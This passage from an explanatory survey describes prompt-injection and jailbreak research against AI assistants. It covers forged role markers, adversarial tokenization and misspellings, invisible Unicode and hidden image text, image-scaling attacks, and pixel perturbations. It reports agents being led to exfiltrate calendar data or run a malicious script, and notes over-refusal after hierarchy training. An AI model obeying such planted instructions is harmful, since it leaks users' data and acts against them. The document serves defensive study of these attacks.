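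The gap is smaller in AgentDojo's longer tasks (10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B), partly because the attack succeeds less often to begin with. On Llama-3.1, which was tested only on banking tasks, the success rate fell from 22.5 per cent with special tokens to 6.7 per cent without them.

### What the special token contributes

The network receives only the embedding vector looked up for each token's number, so Zhan and colleagues left every token of the attack in place and replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. On Llama-3.1, using the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces gave a success rate of 58.4 per cent, compared with 98.2 per cent for the real marker. Using the vector of an unrelated special token, one that marks built-in tool calls, gave 96.1 per cent. The vector of the nearest ordinary token in the vocabulary gave 98.4 per cent, so an attacker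 on this model can use an ordinary token with a similar vector instead of a special token. On Qwen3-8B, the nearest ordinary vector did no better than splitting the marker.

This sensitivity seems to come from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers compared three models before and after tuning, measuring how strongly each favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. Before tuning, special tokens made almost no difference on one model and helped the user's tool on the other two, by a wide margin on Seed-OSS-36B. After tuning, they helped the attacker's tool on all three. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where special tokens appear only at real message boundaries. The model can learn to expect a new instruction after this vector, so it may also expect one after a forged marker with the same vector.

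Qwen3-8B has a small gap because it also responds to the marker's spelling. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker, while keeping the number of tokens the same, lowered direct-harm success by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and changed it by less than 10 points in either direction on the other models.

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. With reasoning turned off, the identity gap for direct harm grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Attacks with special tokens became slightly more successful, while the success rate of attacks with split markers fell from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent, mostly because the model made no tool call. So the special token works on this model without reasoning, but the split marker often works only after the model has reasoned that a new message has begun. Turning reasoning off also widened the gap on Qwen3-32B, from 17.6 to 34.7 points.

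### An earlier experiment that found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had already tried splitting the markers on Qwen3-8B and reached the opposite conclusion, that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag and does not need special tokens. Cutting each marker into single characters lowered the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call from 100.00 to 99.99 per cent, while removing the angle brackets from the markers lowered it to 0.05 per cent.

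Zhan and colleagues made the same character-by-character split and found that it reduced the attack's success by 54 points on the same model. They attribute the disagreement to how the effect was measured. Deng and colleagues had kept only cases in which the attack already worked, and every such case on Qwen3-8B started above 99 per cent, which left almost no room for a fall. To check this, Zhan and colleagues applied a similar measure to their own data, supplying the opening of a tool call and measuring the probability that the attacker's tool would come next. The probability again hardly changed on Qwen3-8B, from 99.998 to 99.860 per cent, but on Llama-3.1 it fell from 95.5 to 55.7 per cent.

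The explanation is convincing because it reproduces the earlier result and shows what the measure missed. Supplying the opening of the call also hides cases in which the model would not have called a tool on its own. The replication is not exact, however, because Deng and colleagues used a template optimised by a search program, while Zhan and colleagues used a fixed one. The earlier conclusion was also partly right about Qwen3-8B, where the marker's appearance matters a great deal.

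### Encoding outside markers as ordinary text

The results for Split suggest a simple defence: make the tokenizer treat any marker in outside text as ordinary characters. The tokenizer library from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has an option for this, but it applies only to tokens that a model's configuration file declares special. Many files list the markers around tool calls and tool results as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, so the option still leaves each of those markers as a single token.

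Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the site, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. With 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, an attacker could still insert at least one working tool or reasoning marker when the option was on. An attack built only from tool markers had an identity gap of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four tested models that declare such tokens. Llama-3.1 and GPT-oss declare none. This attack was 18 to 51 points weaker than the forged system message, which the option blocks.

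The researchers also built an encoder without this vulnerability. It tokenizes the trusted and untrusted parts of the prompt separately, using a copy of the tokenizer that cannot recognise any marker for the untrusted parts. The parts must be separated during tokenization because a tokenizer run later on the joined string would turn the marker characters back into special tokens. The encoder left 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo unchanged, and the defence did not measurably reduce the model's success at ordinary tasks. It requires the application to identify which parts of the prompt came from outside.

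It also depends on the attacker using the standard markers. For each model, Zhan and colleagues tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings on one set of cases and tested the best on another. The table gives direct-harm success rates as percentages.

| Model | Best attack with no defence | Best of six simple respellings against the defence | Best spelling from the search against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
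| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |

On the first three models, the most successful spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose embedding is close to the marker's. The tokenizer leaves ordinary tokens unchanged, and anyone who downloads an open model can look up which ones are close. The encoder is still worth using because it adds little overhead and stops the simplest version of the attack, but an attacker who knows about it can regain most of the lost success rate.

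### Forged roles on closed models

These experiments cover open models on servers that the defender controls. In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues tested closed models where the attacker could not insert special tokens. The planted text imitated these tokens in ordinary characters and forged the model's reply to the harmless tool result, followed by a new request worded as a real user might word it. The researchers call this role spoofing.

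A model might refuse a planted request because it detects the forgery, or because it would refuse the same request from anyone. To tell these reasons apart, the researchers also had the real user make each request and compared the two rates. The table shows results for office tasks from AgentDojo.

| Model | Obeyed the real user (%) | Obeyed the forged user (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 103.6 |
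| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 63.1 |

Opus 5's ratio exceeds 100 per cent by less than the margin of error. In a simpler test, where the planted requests were the kind users make anyway, the forgery succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time on five of six models and 72.5 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

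The main test favoured the attacker because it let the planted text through unchanged, whereas many tools return their results in a structured format that alters line breaks and quotation marks. With AgentDojo's usual format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, at 86.6 per cent of the real user's rate, but not on Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, and those characters altered, it reached 82.6 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 83.6 per cent on Opus 5. So the choice of format can stop a particular attack, but it isn't a dependable defence.

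This result is compatible with the finding that split markers lose most of their force. Qwen3-8B had already inferred a new message from ordinary text, and this attack supplied much more text to infer one from. It is unknown how much more effect a real special token would have on closed models, because nobody outside the companies can run the Reserved condition on them.

Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can reliably identify who is speaking by finding the latest special token and reading the role word after it. But in ordinary training data, judging by content or by anything resembling a marker gives the same answers, so training does not favor the reliable rule. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to identify who had sent a passage when only its content was misleading. It then answered every such question correctly, but still got every question wrong when the passage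 followed a forgery of Qwen's own markers. A version trained on forged markers had the reverse problem.

### Detecting a forged role

The software that builds the prompt knows where each message came from, so it can catch a forgery by comparing the true role with the role the model inferred. The researchers first asked the model whether the user had sent a given passage. This exposed every forgery in their test until they planted a sentence telling the model to attribute everything to a tool. Detection then fell to about zero on Gemma 4 31B and 25 per cent on Qwen3.5-27B.

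They had more success with probes that read the hidden states at every layer and estimate, for each token, whether the model is treating it as tool output. If the probe classifies any token inside a tool result as part of a user or assistant message, the software raises an alarm. Because the alarm depends on the highest-scoring token, an attacker can't hide a forgery by surrounding it with harmless text. The probes worked best when the researchers trained them on conversations made of random tokens, presumably because only the markers in such text indicate the role.

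On both models, the probes caught more than 99 per cent of the forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms, and the planted sentence made no difference. They also outperformed probes trained on examples of real injections. The false-alarm figure comes from about 2,150 clean conversations, which the researchers also used to set the alarm threshold. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand could easily have gone undetected, and at that rate a busy email assistant would raise false alarms daily. The researchers also did not test an attacker who optimises the planted text against the probes, as the spelling search did against the tokenizer defence.

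The method requires access to the model's hidden states, so only the company that runs a closed model can use it on that model. It also detects only false roles. If the stranger asks the assistant to send him the client list, and the model obeys while correctly treating the request as part of an email, the probe does not detect the attack.

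## Characters, tokens and images that the model reads differently from people

Forged role markers are one example of text that reaches the model in a different form from the one on screen. The office worker sees an email as her screen displays it, the software handles it as character codes, and the model receives it as tokens. An attacker can use these differences to show the worker a harmless message while giving the model an instruction. They can also keep a forbidden request readable but change its tokens so that the model no longer refuses it.

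### How a tokenizer divides a word

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer then applies the same joins, in the same order, to new text.

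Suppose the training text contains "cat" five times, "hat" four times and "can" three times. The pair "a" and "t" occurs nine times, more than any other, so the first join makes "at". The most frequent pair is now "c" and "at", with five occurrences, so the second join makes "cat". The third makes "hat". If the procedure stops there, the tokenizer divides three new inputs like this:

| Input | Characters | After the first join | After the second | After the third |
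|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | c · a · t | c · at | cat | cat |
| chat | c · h · a · t | c · h · at | c · h · at | c · hat |
| caat | c · a · a · t | c · a · at | c · a · at | c · a · at |

A person reads "caat" as a misspelling of "cat", but the model receives three tokens, none of which is the token for "cat".

The smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary, so "c · at" and "c · a · t" also spell "cat". A string of $n$ characters has $n-1$ gaps where a token could end, so it can be divided in up to $2^{n-1}$ ways. Many of these divisions need tokens that aren't in the vocabulary (there is no token "ca" here), but the number of valid ones still grows exponentially with length. For example, the Llama 3 tokenizer always divides "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). Models are normally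 trained only on the standard division.

### Refusals under unusual divisions

Models can still understand text that is split into tokens in an unusual way. Geh and colleagues tested small versions of three open models, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, on 15 multiple-choice questions, sampling 128 tokenizations at each distance from the standard one. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew. Zheng and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhan and colleagues, found that Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 per cent of its performance when they split the text into tokens at random.

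Refusals were less robust. Geh and colleagues took a single request for malware, sampled 16 tokenizations at each distance from the standard one, and generated 32 answers to each. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which gives 0 to a refusal or a useless answer and up to 1 to a relevant, accurate one. Answers to the standard tokenization tended to score lowest. On Llama 3, the score rose with distance and then fell, possibly because the model was losing the meaning of the request.

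The researchers then wrote a search program that tries every small change to the current tokenization, keeps the one that makes a compliant opening to the answer most likely, and repeats. The text of the request never changes. The table gives average scores on three sets of harmful requests, first with the standard tokenization and then with the one the search found.

| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
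|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 → 0.275 | 0.176 → 0.517 | 0.272 → 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 → 0.150 | 0.042 → 0.104 | 0.219 → 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 → 0.214 | 0.036 → 0.238 | 0.231 → 0.370 |

The search outperformed three established jailbreak methods on all three sets with Llama 3, but at least one of those methods beat it on every set with Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. The new tokenizations also increased the share of AdvBench requests that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified as safe, from 3.27 to 16.15 per cent.

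In another test, the researchers ended a harmless request with an instruction to be offensive. Across 440 combinations of request, instruction and target reply, the instruction worked more often when they had changed its tokenization.

Geh and colleagues suggest that the cause is the difference in scale between pre-training and safety training. Pre-training on huge amounts of text teaches the model what a string means under many ways of dividing it into tokens, while safety training uses far less data, all of it divided in the standard way. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model differently.

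The attack requires access that the stranger in the office example doesn't have. The attacker needs to see the model's output probabilities for the search and submit tokens instead of text. A planted email contains only characters, which the server's tokenizer divides in the standard way. The attack therefore matters mainly for open models and for services that accept raw tokens.

Such a service can convert the tokens back to text and tokenize it again. This restores the standard division into tokens but can lose information, because different tokens sometimes decode to the same text. Gemma 2 has 8,381 pairs of such tokens and Llama 3 has 309,862. Retokenizing also removes the direct control over tokens that some customers need for fine-tuning.

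### Misspelled and encoded text

An attacker who controls only the characters can still influence the tokens by misspelling words, as with "caat". *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested this on five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using a program that searched for small spelling changes that would break up the words most relevant to safety but leave the prompt readable. Among HarmBench requests that the models had refused, 80 to 100 per cent no longer triggered a refusal at the first token of the answer. Only 48 per cent of these produced harmful output (29 to 65 per cent, depending on the model). Counting every answer that didn't open with a refusal as a success would have roughly doubled the apparent effect.

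The same researchers looked for deliberately broken-up words in 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets and found none, although their scan caught at least 99 per cent of the altered prompts they had planted as a check. This result fits the explanation that safety training covers too few forms of each word. To try to fill this gap, they trained 55 versions of the models with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. On the three model families that allowed a clean comparison, no setting removed the weakness consistently when they changed the random seed or the pool of training prompts.

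Encoding disguises text more thoroughly. Base64, a common way of sending files by email, represents any data with 64 ordinary characters and turns "list" into "bGlzdA==". The worker can't read that, and a search for the word "list" misses it, but language models can often decode it because their training data contains plenty of base64. Simple ciphers, reversed text and rarely used languages can serve the same purpose. An encoding helps an attacker only if the model can decode it, so attackers may have more encodings to choose from when the model is more capable.

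### Invisible characters, look-alikes and hidden text

Unicode, the standard that computers use for text, gives every character a number. The Latin letter "a" is number 97 and the Cyrillic letter "а" is number 1072, although most fonts draw them identically. An attacker can replace a few letters in a word with look-alikes, and a program searching for the word will no longer find it.

Look-alike characters also change the tokens the model receives, so they can weaken the attack, as they did with the forged role markers on Qwen3-235B. A planted sentence may survive better than a marker, because the model can infer a damaged word from the words around it.

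Some Unicode characters take up no space on the screen. Zero-width characters mark where a line may break or control how neighbouring letters join. Tag characters duplicate the letters, digits and punctuation of an ordinary keyboard, but most programs don't display them. The stranger could write a sentence in tag characters after his invoice question. The worker would see only the question, but the email would still contain the sentence, and the tokenizer would pass it to the model. Whether the model understood it would depend on its tokenizer and training.

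Styling can also hide ordinary characters. A web page or formatted email includes display rules, which can make text white on white, shrink it to nothing or place it outside the window. A browser follows these rules, but many programs that prepare pages for a model discard them and keep the text. Mark Riedl's line about time travel reached Bing this way.

### What normalisation removes and damages

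Normalisation converts different forms of the same text into one standard form. Unicode defines several versions. The broadest, NFKC, replaces styled characters, such as full-width or superscript letters, with plain ones. It does not merge the Latin and Cyrillic "a", which belong to different alphabets, and it leaves zero-width and tag characters in place. Removing them takes further steps, each of which can damage legitimate text.

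| Step | What it removes | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC | Styled versions of ordinary characters | Numbers with exponents: 10² becomes 102 |
| Deleting invisible characters | Tag and zero-width characters | Persian spelling, some South Asian scripts, and emoji made of several parts |
| Replacing look-alikes with Latin letters | Disguised words | Russian and Greek text |
| Correcting spelling | Words broken up by misspelling | Names, product codes and program code |
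| Decoding encoded text | Instructions in a known encoding | Ordinary data that happens to resemble encoded text |
| Keeping only text that a browser displays | White-on-white and off-screen text | Image descriptions for blind readers, and sections that open on a click |

Deleting tag characters is a sensible default for most email, since their main legitimate use is in a few flag emoji. Replacing every Cyrillic letter would make the assistant useless to a Russian customer, but the assistant could safely flag words that mix two alphabets. Spelling correction is the least attractive option for an assistant that handles invoices, because a changed digit or surname can matter more than an occasional attack.

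An application could apply the harsher steps only to a copy that it checks for attacks, and give the model a lightly cleaned version. But a separate filter would then check different text from what the model receives, and an attacker could exploit the difference. None of these steps removes a planted instruction written in plain, correctly spelled English.

### How images and sound enter the sequence

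The stranger could also attach a scan of the invoice. A model that accepts images uses an encoder, a separate network that turns the image into a sequence of vectors. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which another component converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same length as the word embeddings, and the software joins them to the vectors for the user's words. The same layers then process both. For audio, an encoder can similarly turn short slices of sound into vectors, or a speech recogniser can first turn the sound into text.

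Text tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker who changes text must move from one token to another. Images can be changed more gradually, because a slightly brighter pixel gives slightly different vectors, and an attacker can combine thousands of these small changes. The simplest image attacks, however, just put words in the image that anyone can read.

### Instructions written in an image

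Models that read scanned documents can also read an instruction written on one, but they don't necessarily obey it. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 scanned documents, each with an ordinary question from the user. In one scenario, the attack had to extract a particular item of invented personal data from the system prompt, which told the model not to reveal the data. In the other, it had to make the model call a particular tool with exactly the right arguments. A plain written description of the attacker's goal never extracted the data from the three closed models and produced the tool call in at most 18 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that a model may treat words in an image as part of the document and give priority to the user's typed question.

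They had more success with a line of text across the top of the image that gave the model the first words of its reply. These words were the call itself for the tool call, and the start of a sentence that the secret would complete for the personal data. The model could then also answer the user's question, so the two requests did not conflict.

A second language model rewrote the line up to 32 times per round for up to 50 rounds, and a third scored the target's replies. The table compares the plain description with the best wording from this search. All figures are percentages.

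| Model | Data revealed, plain description | Data revealed, after search | Tool called, plain description | Tool called, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 99 | 9 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 99 | 18 | 85 |

The success rates after search count a document as a success if any of up to 1,600 attempts worked. A single attempt with the basic version of the line produced the tool call in only 4 per cent of cases on Opus 4.7, 6 per cent on GPT-5.5 and 32 per cent on Gemini. The search also used the user's real question and the target model's replies, neither of which the stranger would normally have. To simulate an attacker who can't query the target, the researchers took images optimised on Opus 4.7 and tried them on the other two models. The tool call succeeded in 20 per cent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39 per cent on Gemini. When they kept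 the same model but moved the wording to a different document with a different question, the rates were 30 and 56 per cent.

An image can also make a text attack more effective. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to chat channels, with its usual warnings about untrusted messages. They tried to make it overwrite one of its own configuration files. Even after a long search, they found no text that worked alone on GPT-5.5, and text alone worked in 32 per cent of cases on Gemini. A basic text injection paired with an optimised image worked in 90 per cent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100 per cent on Gemini. They then sent one such image and a text message to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

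The line at the top of the image is small but readable. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how to make such text nearly invisible to people. A program picks a suitable region of the image and adjusts the text's font and colour to match the background. Chen and colleagues point out that the tests of this method gave the model no competing user request, which makes the attack easier.

### Text that appears when the image shrinks

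Many applications shrink large images before passing them to the model. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps some pixels and drops the rest. For example, reducing an image from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 keeps one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can control the entire reduced image by changing only those, which make up about 6 per cent of the full image and are scattered among unchanged pixels.

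Other methods calculate each new pixel from several old ones. Bicubic scaling uses a block of 16 but gives some much more weight, so the attacker concentrates on those. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a tool that makes small changes in the dark areas of a picture. When the application shrinks the picture, the background turns red and black letters appear on it. The security company first had to identify which scaling method each target used, so it uploaded test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles.

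Trail of Bits' main demonstration attacked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When a user uploaded an apparently harmless image, text hidden in it made the assistant send the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address. The assistant was connected to the automation service Zapier, with settings that approved every tool call without asking the user. Trail of Bits also got hidden text through to the model in Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio made the attack harder to notice because it displayed the full-size image rather than the reduced one that the model received. Trail of Bits did not measure how often the attack worked.

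Trail of Bits recommends that applications limit the size of image uploads instead of shrinking them, or show the user exactly what the model will receive. A preview helps when someone uploads a picture by hand, but does little when an assistant opens attachments while the user is in a meeting. The company considers it more important to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call.

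*Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the same research, listed audio transformations as another possible route for prompt injection. Applications often compress or resample a recording before the model receives it. In principle, this could reveal speech that a listener would miss in the original, as shrinking an image can reveal hidden text.

### Small changes to many pixels

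The remaining image attacks need no legible writing. The attacker makes a small change to every pixel, choosing the changes so that the resulting vectors push the model towards a particular reply. If $x$ is the original image, $p$ the user's prompt and $y^*$ the reply the attacker wants, the basic problem is to find the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; \log P(y^* \mid x + \delta,\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

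The term $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the budget $\epsilon$ limits it so that the picture looks almost the same. A common budget is 16/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a given reply and adjust all the pixels together. A closed model returns only text, so attackers usually optimise the image on surrogates, which are open models whose internal calculations they can see (*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, 2026). They then have to rely on the image also working on the closed target.

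Yang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer between open models. Their attacker knew the user's prompt and the original image but had no access to the target's weights, hidden states or system prompt. In one test, the user asked whether a photograph contained any cutlery, and the attacker wanted the model to name an animal instead, as if it had been given a different question and a picture of a sheep. The method optimises for the attacker's chosen reply and also pulls the model's middle-layer hidden states towards those of the attacker's task. The table gives the percentage of images that made each target perform the attacker's task, using the surrogate that worked best for that target.

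| Target model | MSCOCO photographs | ImageNet photographs | TextVQA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-llama2 | 28.43 | 27.18 | 52.94 |
| MiniGPT4-vicuna | 90.20 | 69.90 | 51.82 |
| InstructBLIP | 90.57 | 94.17 | 82.35 |
| BLIP-2 | 96.08 | 93.20 | 81.37 |
| BLIVA | 91.18 | 94.17 | 88.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.75 | 29.41 | 20.59 |

The average is 66.36 per cent, compared with 40.73 per cent for the best of four earlier methods. An attacker who can't test surrogates against the target would not know which to choose, so the average is somewhat optimistic. Despite this average, the attack was weak on Qwen2.5-VL, where earlier methods did better on two of the three sets. Success was generally higher between models of similar design, and five of the six targets belong to a closely related group of older models, so the average is a poor guide to how the attack would perform on a different design.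 Optimising the middle layers rather than the early or final ones made little difference. On MiniGPT4-vicuna, it gave 90.16 per cent, compared with 89.20 for early layers and 87.25 for final ones.

Yang and colleagues did not test any closed models, but Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) did in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, using the same budget of 16/255. They combined pixel changes with a very faint overlay of the target text. When asked to describe a picture, GPT-4o gave something close to the attacker's sentence in 74 per cent of cases, GPT-5 in 53 per cent, Gemini 2.5 in 81 per cent and Claude 4.5 in 7 per cent. The sentences were harmless, such as a suggestion to search for a conference. The test was also lenient, since it counted any reply that a judge model rated above 0.3 for similarity to the target. The average ratings on the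 first three models were only 0.25 to 0.35.

A second test asked the models science questions and tried to make them answer "None of the above". This worked in 82 per cent of cases on GPT-4o, 58 per cent on GPT-5, 79 per cent on Gemini 2.5 and 2 per cent on Claude 4.5. The replies from GPT-4o had an average similarity to the target of 0.82, so most of them must have matched it closely. Small pixel changes could therefore force a short, fixed reply from some closed models.

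But Chen and colleagues found that the method rarely forced a harmful action. On GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Ding and colleagues' attack extracted the personal data in at most 1 per cent of cases. It produced the tool call in 10 per cent of cases on Gemini and never on the other two. Chen and colleagues also built a stronger version that used three recent open models as surrogates and had no limit on the size of the pixel changes, but it failed every time. These results do not contradict Ding and colleagues', because Chen and colleagues tested newer models and set much stricter goals. A tool call has to be correct to the last character, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ possible replies of 20 tokens. An image that makes a surrogate produce exactly one of them may make a different model produce only something similar.

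Pixel changes are also fragile. When Yang and colleagues saved their MSCOCO images again as JPEG files, the attack's success rate fell from 90 to 100 per cent down to 6 to 13 per cent on the five models they tested. Another defence, SmoothVLM, makes five copies of the image, blanks out a random fifth of the pixels in each and takes the majority answer. It reduced the success rate to below 1 per cent on the same images and below 10 per cent on the TextVQA images. The attacker had prepared the images to withstand rotation, blur and noise but not JPEG compression or SmoothVLM, so an attack designed for these defences might do better. SmoothVLM also requires five runs of the model for every image, and the missing pixels could make small print on a scanned invoice hard to read. JPEG compression takes little enough computing to apply to every attachment, but it leaves a clearly written instruction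 as legible as the rest of the page.

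## How the model judges whose text it is reading

Suppose the stranger asks for the client list in a plain English email with no forged markers, odd characters or doctored images, and the email reaches the model under a correct tool label. The model's response then depends on how it learned to identify the source of a text and how much authority it learned to give each source.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

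Early chat models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's system prompt. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) blamed this for injections, jailbreaks and leaked system prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the instruction hierarchy, using examples in which instructions in the system, user and tool text conflicted.

A model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would be useless, since a customer may reasonably ask a car-sales assistant to answer in Spanish. The researchers therefore separated lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones from those that don't. For instructions that fit, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that don't fit, they trained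 the model to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent. In one example, the system prompt asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text says that the model is now a greeting bot and must output a greeting. The correct answer lists the verbs in that text.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" treats every instruction in a web page or tool result as one the model should ignore. To teach the model this, it trained a second model to write injections that fooled the first, then trained the first to give the answer it would have given without the injection.

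Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63 per cent. It also improved by up to 34 per cent against attacks that the researchers had excluded from training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. However, the model refused more often on two sets of harmless requests designed to be borderline. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

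OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the current ranking as a procedure. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting from the top. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this intersection is not empty} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

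Suppose the developer requires replies in English only, the worker asks for a summary of under 100 words, and an email contains an instruction to reply in French only. Many replies would satisfy the developer and the worker, but none of them would be in French, so the model ignores the email's instruction.

The stranger's order to send the client list is harder to exclude. If nobody has forbidden the assistant to send files, it can summarise the mail and also follow that order, so under a literal reading of the procedure, the model should obey. Wallace and colleagues' blanket rule for tool output avoids this, but it would also stop an assistant from following installation instructions that the worker had asked it to look up. A developer who relies on the ranking therefore needs an explicit higher-level rule about orders found in emails.

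### Models that ignore the ranking

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models rank the system prompt above the user's message, using conflicts that a program could check. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible demands, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. It put one demand in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, for a total of 1,200 cases. The six models, which included GPT-4o, a Claude model and two sizes of Llama, obeyed a single demand 75 to 91 per cent of the time. When two demands conflicted, they obeyed the system prompt in only 9.6 to 45.8 per cent of cases on average.

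Telling the model that it must always follow the system-level demand helped, but the best result was only 63.8 per cent, for GPT-4o on short prompts. Larger models did not necessarily do better, since GPT-4o averaged 40.8 per cent and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 45.8 per cent. The models also tended strongly to follow certain demands, whichever role they came from.

These figures overstate how often models followed the user over the system, because a reply that satisfied neither demand also counted as a failure. They also describe older models. GPT-5-Mini followed the system text in 84 per cent of cases on OpenAI's own test of conflicts between system and user, even before Guo and colleagues trained it further. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still calls the hierarchy brittle in proprietary models, but cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025.

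A model can also pass such tests without using the ranking. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts that limited what a model could discuss. One example was a finance assistant that must refuse to recommend particular investments, paired with a user message asking for such a recommendation. They then added a sentence, either to the user's message or to the system prompt, telling the model to ignore its constraints. A model that follows the ranking should refuse if the sentence is in the user's message, but comply if it is in the system prompt, because the developer has lifted the restriction.

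A GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on data built to Wallace and colleagues' recipe refused 99.8 per cent of the time when the test sentence came from the user and 99.2 per cent when it came from the system prompt. Before this training, it refused 100 per cent of the time for the user and 74 per cent for the system prompt. On this test, hierarchy training made the model less sensitive to roles. It had apparently learned to refuse that kind of sentence regardless of its source.

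### Position and task type as shortcuts

To find out what such training teaches, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the user's text could pass for an instruction, but the correct answer treated it as data. They then tested the model on real attacks. The training set contained none, so the model could not have memorised them.

The model resisted many of these attacks partly because it chose which text to follow by the type of task, rather than by whether the text came from the system or the user. It followed a user's request for a grammar check, apparently because grammar checking was like the system tasks in its training data. When the researchers swapped the system and user text, its answers hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to one set of extraction attacks from 33 to 96 per cent, and to one set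 of hijacking attacks from 33 to 72 per cent.

The retrained model had a different weakness. It always resisted a simple attack when the main instruction opened the system prompt, but it did so less than half the time when a general remark came first, such as a sentence saying that it was an AI assistant. The researchers then changed only the position numbers, which the network uses to locate each token in the sequence, and kept the words the same. Numbering the main instruction as if it were further from the start weakened its effect in the same way. The model seemed to give priority to the earliest tokens and treat all later ones roughly equally.

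This is awkward for developers, whose system prompts often open with pleasantries or background. It also fits Edelman and colleagues' argument that ordinary training data does not push a model to rely on the role labels over a shortcut that produces the same answers.

### Probing which role the model assigns

Suppose the assistant does send the client list. It may have mistaken the email for the worker's words, or it may have recognized it as an email and obeyed it anyway. Outputs alone can't show which explanation is right. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to distinguish between the two in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by using probes on the model's hidden states.

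Ye and colleagues trained their probe on 250 passages of ordinary web text, each placed under five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical under every label, the probe could only learn the effect of the label itself. A probe trained on real conversations could instead succeed by learning style, since users tend to ask questions and models tend to reason in terse notes. Where a template forced extra text in front of a passage, the researchers added filler elsewhere to keep positions comparable.

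At each layer, the probe turns a token's hidden state $h_t$ into a probability for each role $r$:

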